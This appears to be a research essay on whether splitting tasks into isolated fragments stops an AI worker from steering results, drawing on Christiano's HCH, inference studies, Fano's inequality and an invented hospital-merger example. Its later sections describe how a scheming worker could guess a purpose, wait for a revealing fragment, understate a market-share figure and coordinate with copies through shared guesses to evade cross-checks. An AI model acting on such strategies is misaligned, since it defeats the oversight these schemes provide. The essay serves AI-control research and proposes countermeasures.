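Unlike a hint, the purpose of a task affects which subquestions someone asks and what details they include. Deleting the sentence that states the purpose may therefore not hide it from the worker, because the rest of the fragment may still reveal it, just as "you-know-who" still revealed Voldemort. The success of factored decomposition against hints is therefore only weak evidence that it would keep a worker ignorant of the purpose.

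Even when a worker can guess where an isolated question came from, it can't treat identical questions from different sources differently, except by chance. Suppose a vaccine trial and a child's homework both produce the question "What is 9 as a percentage of 214?" A worker that assumed every such question came from a trial would assume the same about the homework. Its answer would depend on its guess, whether or not the guess was right.

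A model's guess about the purpose of a question can still change its answer, as GPT-4's replies changed when several questions together showed that they came from a personality survey. Researchers could measure this by stating different purposes with the same fragment and comparing the answers, much as Anthropic's researchers did with the hint. If the answers stayed the same even when the prompt stated the purpose, it would matter less whether an isolated worker could infer it.

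## What the cases imply for a worker who sees one fragment

The experiments that come closest to showing what a worker could infer from one fragment differ in how much text the model received, how many answers were possible and how much prior information it had.

| What the model had to infer | Text it received | Possible answers | Help from prior knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Reddit users (Staab and colleagues) | About 11 comments | From two (sex) to any place on Earth (location) | Comments came from forums where people reveal such facts | First guess matched a human reader's label in 85.5% of cases |
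| Gender of dating-site users (eggsyntax) | About 300 words | Two | Little, as the split was about even | 86% matched what users reported |
| An author's name (Järviniemi) | Two short messages | Anyone, though few Finns write on LessWrong | The author's published writing | Right in 12 of 30 runs |
| Whether a transcript was a test (Li and colleagues) | The whole transcript | Two | Familiar benchmark formats | AUROC of 0.89 for the best model |
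| That questions came from a personality survey (Salecha and colleagues) | Five questions | Open | Many such surveys in training data | Over 90% for three of the models |
| A hidden prompt (Ye and colleagues, using GPT-4o) | One output of up to 256 tokens | Practically unlimited | Four examples | 4% recovered word for word |
| The purpose of a request (Wang, Li and colleagues) | The whole request without sensitive values | Open | General knowledge | First guess right for 93 to 99% of tasks |
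| A user's wrong hint (Anthropic's decomposition study) | One subquestion without the hint | Usually one wrong option | None | Accuracy fell by 9 points, against 29 with the hint in view |

The last row measures influence on the answer, not inference, but it is the only one where the model worked on isolated pieces.

Scoring well on a choice between two answers takes little information. Identifying a writer's gender takes 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and a reader who is right 86 per cent of the time has gained about 0.42 bits on average from the essay. Identifying one of 64 equally likely purposes takes 6 bits. The gender result therefore doesn't show that a model could infer a purpose from 300 words, although a fragment may contain stronger clues to its purpose than an essay does to its author's gender.

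The survey and the requests come closest to a worker's problem, because the model had to infer what each text was for. But the survey had a well-known format, and the requests were complete.

### Where a fragment resembles these texts

A specific name makes a fragment much more revealing. A worker could identify a company's project from even a product code if the project appeared in the worker's training data. If the project is private, the code might still identify the company, and the company's business limits what the project could be.

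Template wording can also identify the scheme that sent a fragment, if the worker has come across the template before.

The worker may also know who usually sends such tasks. Suppose there are 64 possible purposes, but 90 per cent of the tasks that reach a particular model are for checking insurance claims. The worker can guess "insurance claims" without reading anything and be right nine times out of ten. It starts with about 1.1 bits of uncertainty, instead of the 6 bits it would have if all the purposes were equally likely. A company that runs a private copy of a model for one job creates this situation. Rewording the fragments can't change it, but mixing in subtasks from other jobs could.

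In other ways, a fragment is less revealing than the texts in the table. It is often much shorter, and its style is impersonal if a program or a model wrote it. People writing about their own lives mention jobs, towns and children in passing, but a subquestion can leave out almost everything the worker doesn't need. A fragment's larger task also has many more possible purposes than an author has possible sexes or age groups.

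### The argument that isolation prevents steering

The safety argument for isolating workers has three premises:

1. Each worker sees only a fragment of the task.
2. A fragment does not reveal the purpose of the task.
3. A worker that does not know the purpose cannot steer the result towards an aim of its own.

If all three are true, no worker can steer the result. This argument is a reconstruction. The idea of small, separate questions comes largely from Paul Christiano, but he was trying to solve different problems.

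Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a person, Hugh, who can put questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too, so every copy of Hugh can consult further copies. Christiano calls this tree of assistants HCH and suggests it as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment.

HCH does not require the copies to work in isolation. In a comment on the post, Vaniver gives the example of proving a mathematical conjecture. The first Hugh looks at the whole problem, decides that he could solve it with three smaller results, and asks for each one separately. A copy who receives one of these requests may split it again. But Vaniver also suggests that Hugh could pass down the whole chain of questions so far, in case some of them depend on one another in a circle. A copy with that chain would know what its question was for.

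Christiano makes the case for very small questions in *Universality and security amplification*, while trying to protect such a group from attacks. An attack is a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Showing the argument to ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because all ten will fall for it. Christiano therefore proposes splitting every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

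He defines the complexity of a question *Q* as −log µ(*Q*), where µ(*Q*) is the probability that a person who makes up questions at random would produce *Q*. Half of the time, this person first makes up a larger question and then picks one of the *N* subquestions that would come up in answering it. Let *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on be all the larger questions that could lead to the subquestion *Q*′. Then:

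µ(*Q*′) > Σ µ(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*

A subquestion is simpler than its parent if it has a higher probability. This must be the case if the parent makes up at most 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of all possible parents, where *N* is the number of subquestions per question. With 16 subquestions, that limit is 1/32, so the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the parent.

This condition is close to the second premise, because it requires that nobody can guess the parent question from the subquestion with much more than a 3 per cent chance of being right. But a worker can know the purpose without knowing the parent question. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If a subquestion had 32 equally likely parents, all about the same vaccine trial, the subquestion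 would meet his condition, and the worker would still know that it was working on the trial. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity.

He would feel fairly safe if workers could only ever receive 10⁸ different questions, and unsafe with 10³⁰. Researchers call this kind of restriction low-bandwidth oversight. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word sequences, although the permitted set could include common questions of any length. With only 10⁸ questions, someone could write down the worker's answer to each one and use the list instead of the worker. At Christiano's pace of one question every 30 seconds, answering all 10⁸ would take one person about 500 years, or 500 people about one year.

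The safety of this scheme comes mainly from being able to test the possible questions in advance. In principle, it would still work if a worker guessed the purpose, as long as people had already checked how the worker would answer. But the scheme also makes the system less capable. In Christiano's translation example, no translator sees a whole sentence, so the translation gets worse.

Both of Christiano's texts are about workers who are trying to help. He expects copies of himself to make an honest effort, and worries that a bad argument might corrupt them. The third premise is about a worker with its own aims from the start, so that premise needs a separate defence.

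### Who still sees the whole task

The first premise is false for at least one participant, because someone has to split the original question and combine the answers. If the same model does every job, one copy sees the whole task. That copy can steer the result toward one conclusion by choosing the subquestions or ignoring answers that contradict that conclusion. This may be how the user's wrong hint still had an effect in Anthropic's decomposition study.

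A person or a weaker, more trusted model could do this job instead, as the small local model does in PAPILLON. But a worker may still be able to mislead them if they can't judge its answers.

Workers can also regain context as the task goes on. Answers to early subquestions become part of later ones, so a worker in the third round may read what several others have found. A worker that can ask for clarification could learn more by choosing its questions well. Staab and colleagues simulated something similar with chatbots that had hidden instructions to learn a user's home location, age and sex through friendly conversation. Over 224 conversations, the chatbots inferred these facts correctly 59 per cent of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. GPT-4 played both sides, so real people might have revealed more or less.

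A group of workers can produce a bad result even if none of them steers it. Christiano gives the example of splitting a decision into two questions, first "What does the user want?" and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Neither question seems dangerous, but together they produce a system that pursues its own account of the user's values, whether or not the user would agree with what it does.

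### A limit on what any worker can infer

Almost every question makes some purposes more likely than others, so the second premise is too strong if it means that a fragment reveals nothing. More realistically, a fragment leaves the worker too uncertain to guess well. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, gives the minimum error rate for a given level of uncertainty.

The uncertainty here is the number of bits the worker still lacks after reading the fragment, on average. For example, 16 equally likely purposes leave 4 bits. To remove all of this uncertainty, the worker would have to find out whether its best guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit. If the guess was wrong, it would also have to find out which other purpose was right. That takes at most log₂ of the number of purposes, and it is necessary only when the guess is wrong. So:

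remaining uncertainty ≤ 1 + error rate × log₂(number of purposes)

Rearranging this gives:

error rate ≥ (remaining uncertainty − 1) / log₂(number of purposes)

For 64 possible purposes, log₂ 64 is 6. If the fragment leaves 4 bits of uncertainty about the purpose, the worker must be wrong at least 3/6, or 50 per cent, of the time. If it leaves 2 bits, the minimum is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. At 1 bit, the formula gives a minimum of zero, but a more exact version gives about 9 per cent.

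No worker, however able, can beat this limit, because the missing information isn't in the fragment. But the calculation has to include anything else the worker knows about this particular task. If it has read news reports about the vaccine trial, it may need much less from the fragment.

A worker with a minimum error rate of 50 per cent can still have learned a great deal, because a random choice among 64 purposes would be right only 1.6 per cent of the time. But the real error rate can be much higher than the minimum. Four bits of remaining uncertainty could mean that one purpose has a 50 per cent chance and the other 63 share the rest, or that 16 purposes are equally likely, in which case the worker's best guess is wrong 94 per cent of the time.

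Those 16 purposes may have a lot in common, however. Suppose the 64 purposes fall evenly into four fields, one of which is medicine. A fragment that reveals only the field leaves 4 bits of uncertainty. A worker given a medical task would nearly always fail to name the exact purpose, but it would always know that the task was medical, which may be all it needs to know.

The average can also hide some revealing fragments. If two thirds of the fragments leave all 6 bits of uncertainty and the other third leave none, the average is again 4 bits, but a worker that receives a fragment from that last third would know the purpose for certain.

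Nobody knows how much uncertainty a real fragment leaves about its purpose. Researchers could ask a model to assign probabilities to a list of purposes and compare them with the true purpose. Such a test could prove that a set of fragments reveals its purpose, but not that the fragments are safe against every future model, because a better model might infer more from the same words.

A model's apparent failure to notice a harmful purpose is also weak evidence about what it can infer. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that its model Claude had helped with harmful work that people presented to it in harmless-looking pieces. Claude did not refuse, but it might have been able to infer the purpose from a piece if someone had asked. The case also illustrates a drawback of isolating workers from the larger task. Not knowing the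 purpose might stop a hostile worker from steering the task, but it can also stop a well-meaning one from refusing it.

### Three fragments of one task

Suppose that a competition authority has to decide whether two hospitals may merge. A scheme splits up the work and sends these fragments, all invented, to three workers:

- "Sort these numbers from largest to smallest: 17, 41, 8, 29, 5."
- "Which sentence is more certain: 'Patients would go elsewhere if waiting times rose' or 'Patients might go elsewhere if waiting times rose'?"
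- "What was St Aldhelm's Hospital's market share for planned operations in its county last year?"

The next table assumes 64 purposes that were equally likely at the start. Its figures for remaining uncertainty are rough guesses for illustration.

| Fragment | Uncertainty left | Minimum error rate | Error rate if the remaining purposes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers | About 6 bits | 83% | 98% |
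| Comparing sentences | About 4 bits | 50% | 94% |
| Market share | About 2 bits | 17% | 75% |

The sorting task reveals almost nothing about the larger task, but a careful worker might notice that the five numbers add up to 100 and guess that they are percentages. The scheme could prevent this by having a program multiply each number by 7 and add 3 before sending them out. This keeps the order but changes the total.

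The worker can tell from the comparison that the task concerns health care and probably patients' choice of hospital. It doesn't need most of that context, because the sentences differ by only one word. The scheme could instead have the worker judge whether "would" or "might" is more certain. But if the worker had to decide whether the patients' statements were convincing, it would need to know what they were about.

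The request for a market share is the strongest clue, even though it doesn't mention a merger, because people usually ask about market share when they are interested in competition. The worker might narrow the likely requester down to an authority reviewing a merger, a lawyer defending one, an investor estimating its chance of approval or a journalist writing about it. If the worker's training data included news of the planned merger, it could connect the fragment to that merger from just a name and a county.

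If the people running the scheme already have the figures, they can ask a worker for 18,400 as a percentage of 44,900 without mentioning the hospital. If the worker has to find the figures, the request must name the hospital, and a worker with web search might then find reports of the merger while looking for the market share.

### Acting on a guess

A worker can act on a suspicion that it is being tested, or that its fragment belongs to a merger case. The third premise leaves out this possibility because it treats knowledge of the purpose as all or nothing. *Truesight* makes a similar claim about tests, that "you cannot game an evaluation you cannot detect".

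Suppose a worker gains 10 units from altering an answer if it has guessed the purpose correctly, and nothing if it hasn't. In either case, it loses 1 unit on average from the risk of detection. Altering the answer is then worthwhile if the guess has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the remaining purposes are equally likely, this chance is about 2 per cent for the sorting task, 6 per cent for the comparison and 25 per cent for the market share, so the worker would alter only the market share. More checking could prevent this too, if it raised the expected loss from detection above 2.5 units.

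A patient worker could answer honestly until it received a fragment whose purpose it was sure about. It would need to know when its guesses are good. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that used GPT-4 to infer facts about Reddit users and attached a confidence score to each. Accuracy ranged from 85 to 100 per cent across the confidence groups. Two of the researchers judged which inferences were correct, and both had to agree, but this is a weaker check than asking the users. By comparison, GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident when it guessed the ages of dating-site users, and a worker with that fault would often act on wrong guesses.

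A worker may not even need to settle on one purpose. In all four explanations for the market-share question, a lower figure would make the merger look less harmful to competition. So a worker that wanted the merger to go ahead would know to understate the figure, even if it didn't know who had asked and had 2 bits of uncertainty about the purpose.

Some aims require no knowledge of the larger task at all. A worker that wanted to promote a company could praise it wherever its name came up, and one that only wanted to cause damage could make small errors in everything it did.

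Isolation still makes many kinds of steering harder. To steer a decision, a worker has to know how changing its answer will affect the result. A worker that sorts five unexplained numbers can't tell whether putting 29 above 41 would help the merger or hurt it. A program would also detect the wrong order immediately.

Fragments that reveal little tend to be mechanical, and mechanical work is often easy to check. Judging whether evidence is convincing takes more context and is much harder to check. Isolation therefore tends to give the least protection to work that is hard to check, which is where people most need it.

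The person running the scheme could also send fragments whose correct answers they already know. If an isolated worker would alter its answer to a real question, it would probably do the same for an identical test question. This works only if the test questions look like the revealing fragments, because a patient worker would answer the others honestly.

### Copies that guess alike

Changing the outcome of a large task may require workers to alter many answers. Isolation stops them from agreeing on a plan, but copies of one model can make the same guess without exchanging messages, because they have the same training and, apart from random variation, respond to the same text in the same way.

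Copies of a model can agree with one another much more often than they are right. In Järviniemi's test with two short messages, Opus 4.7 gave the same name in about 46 per cent of the possible pairs among its 30 runs. About two thirds of these matching pairs named the wrong person.

A shared guess could be enough for a simple joint plan, such as making any merger look harmless. Each copy could follow that plan and expect the others to do the same.

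The effect could be large even if each worker's guess is poor. Suppose 100 workers each shift an overall score by one point in the direction their guess suggests. If the guesses are independent coin tosses, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total is typically about 10 points in a random direction. If each worker is right 60 per cent of the time, the total averages 20 points in the intended direction. If they all make the same guess, the total is 100 points, in the intended direction if the guess is right and in the opposite direction if it is wrong.

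Asking several copies the same question and comparing their answers helps catch random faults. *Universality and security amplification* calls the general problem reliability amplification. If each copy fails once in a million cases and the failures are independent, two will fail together only once in a trillion. But if every copy makes the same guess from the same words, the guesses are not independent, so comparing the answers may not expose them.

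Using models from different developers should help, though they may still make some of the same guesses. Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT named the same author for two of Kelsey Piper's five texts. But in the study by Li and colleagues, models from different developers disagreed about what a sentence on grading implied.

Copies could also share knowledge through training, even if none of them remembers the current task. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano describes a practical version of the tree in which one algorithm predicts what the person would say at every level. That algorithm would presumably see both whole questions and their subquestions during training, and could learn which subquestions usually come from which kinds of task. A worker built from it might then recognise the purpose of a fragment that a newcomer could not interpret. Developers could keep the scheme's records out of the training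 data, but would then lose the chance to train a model on small, explicit steps, which was one of Ought's main reasons for splitting up tasks.
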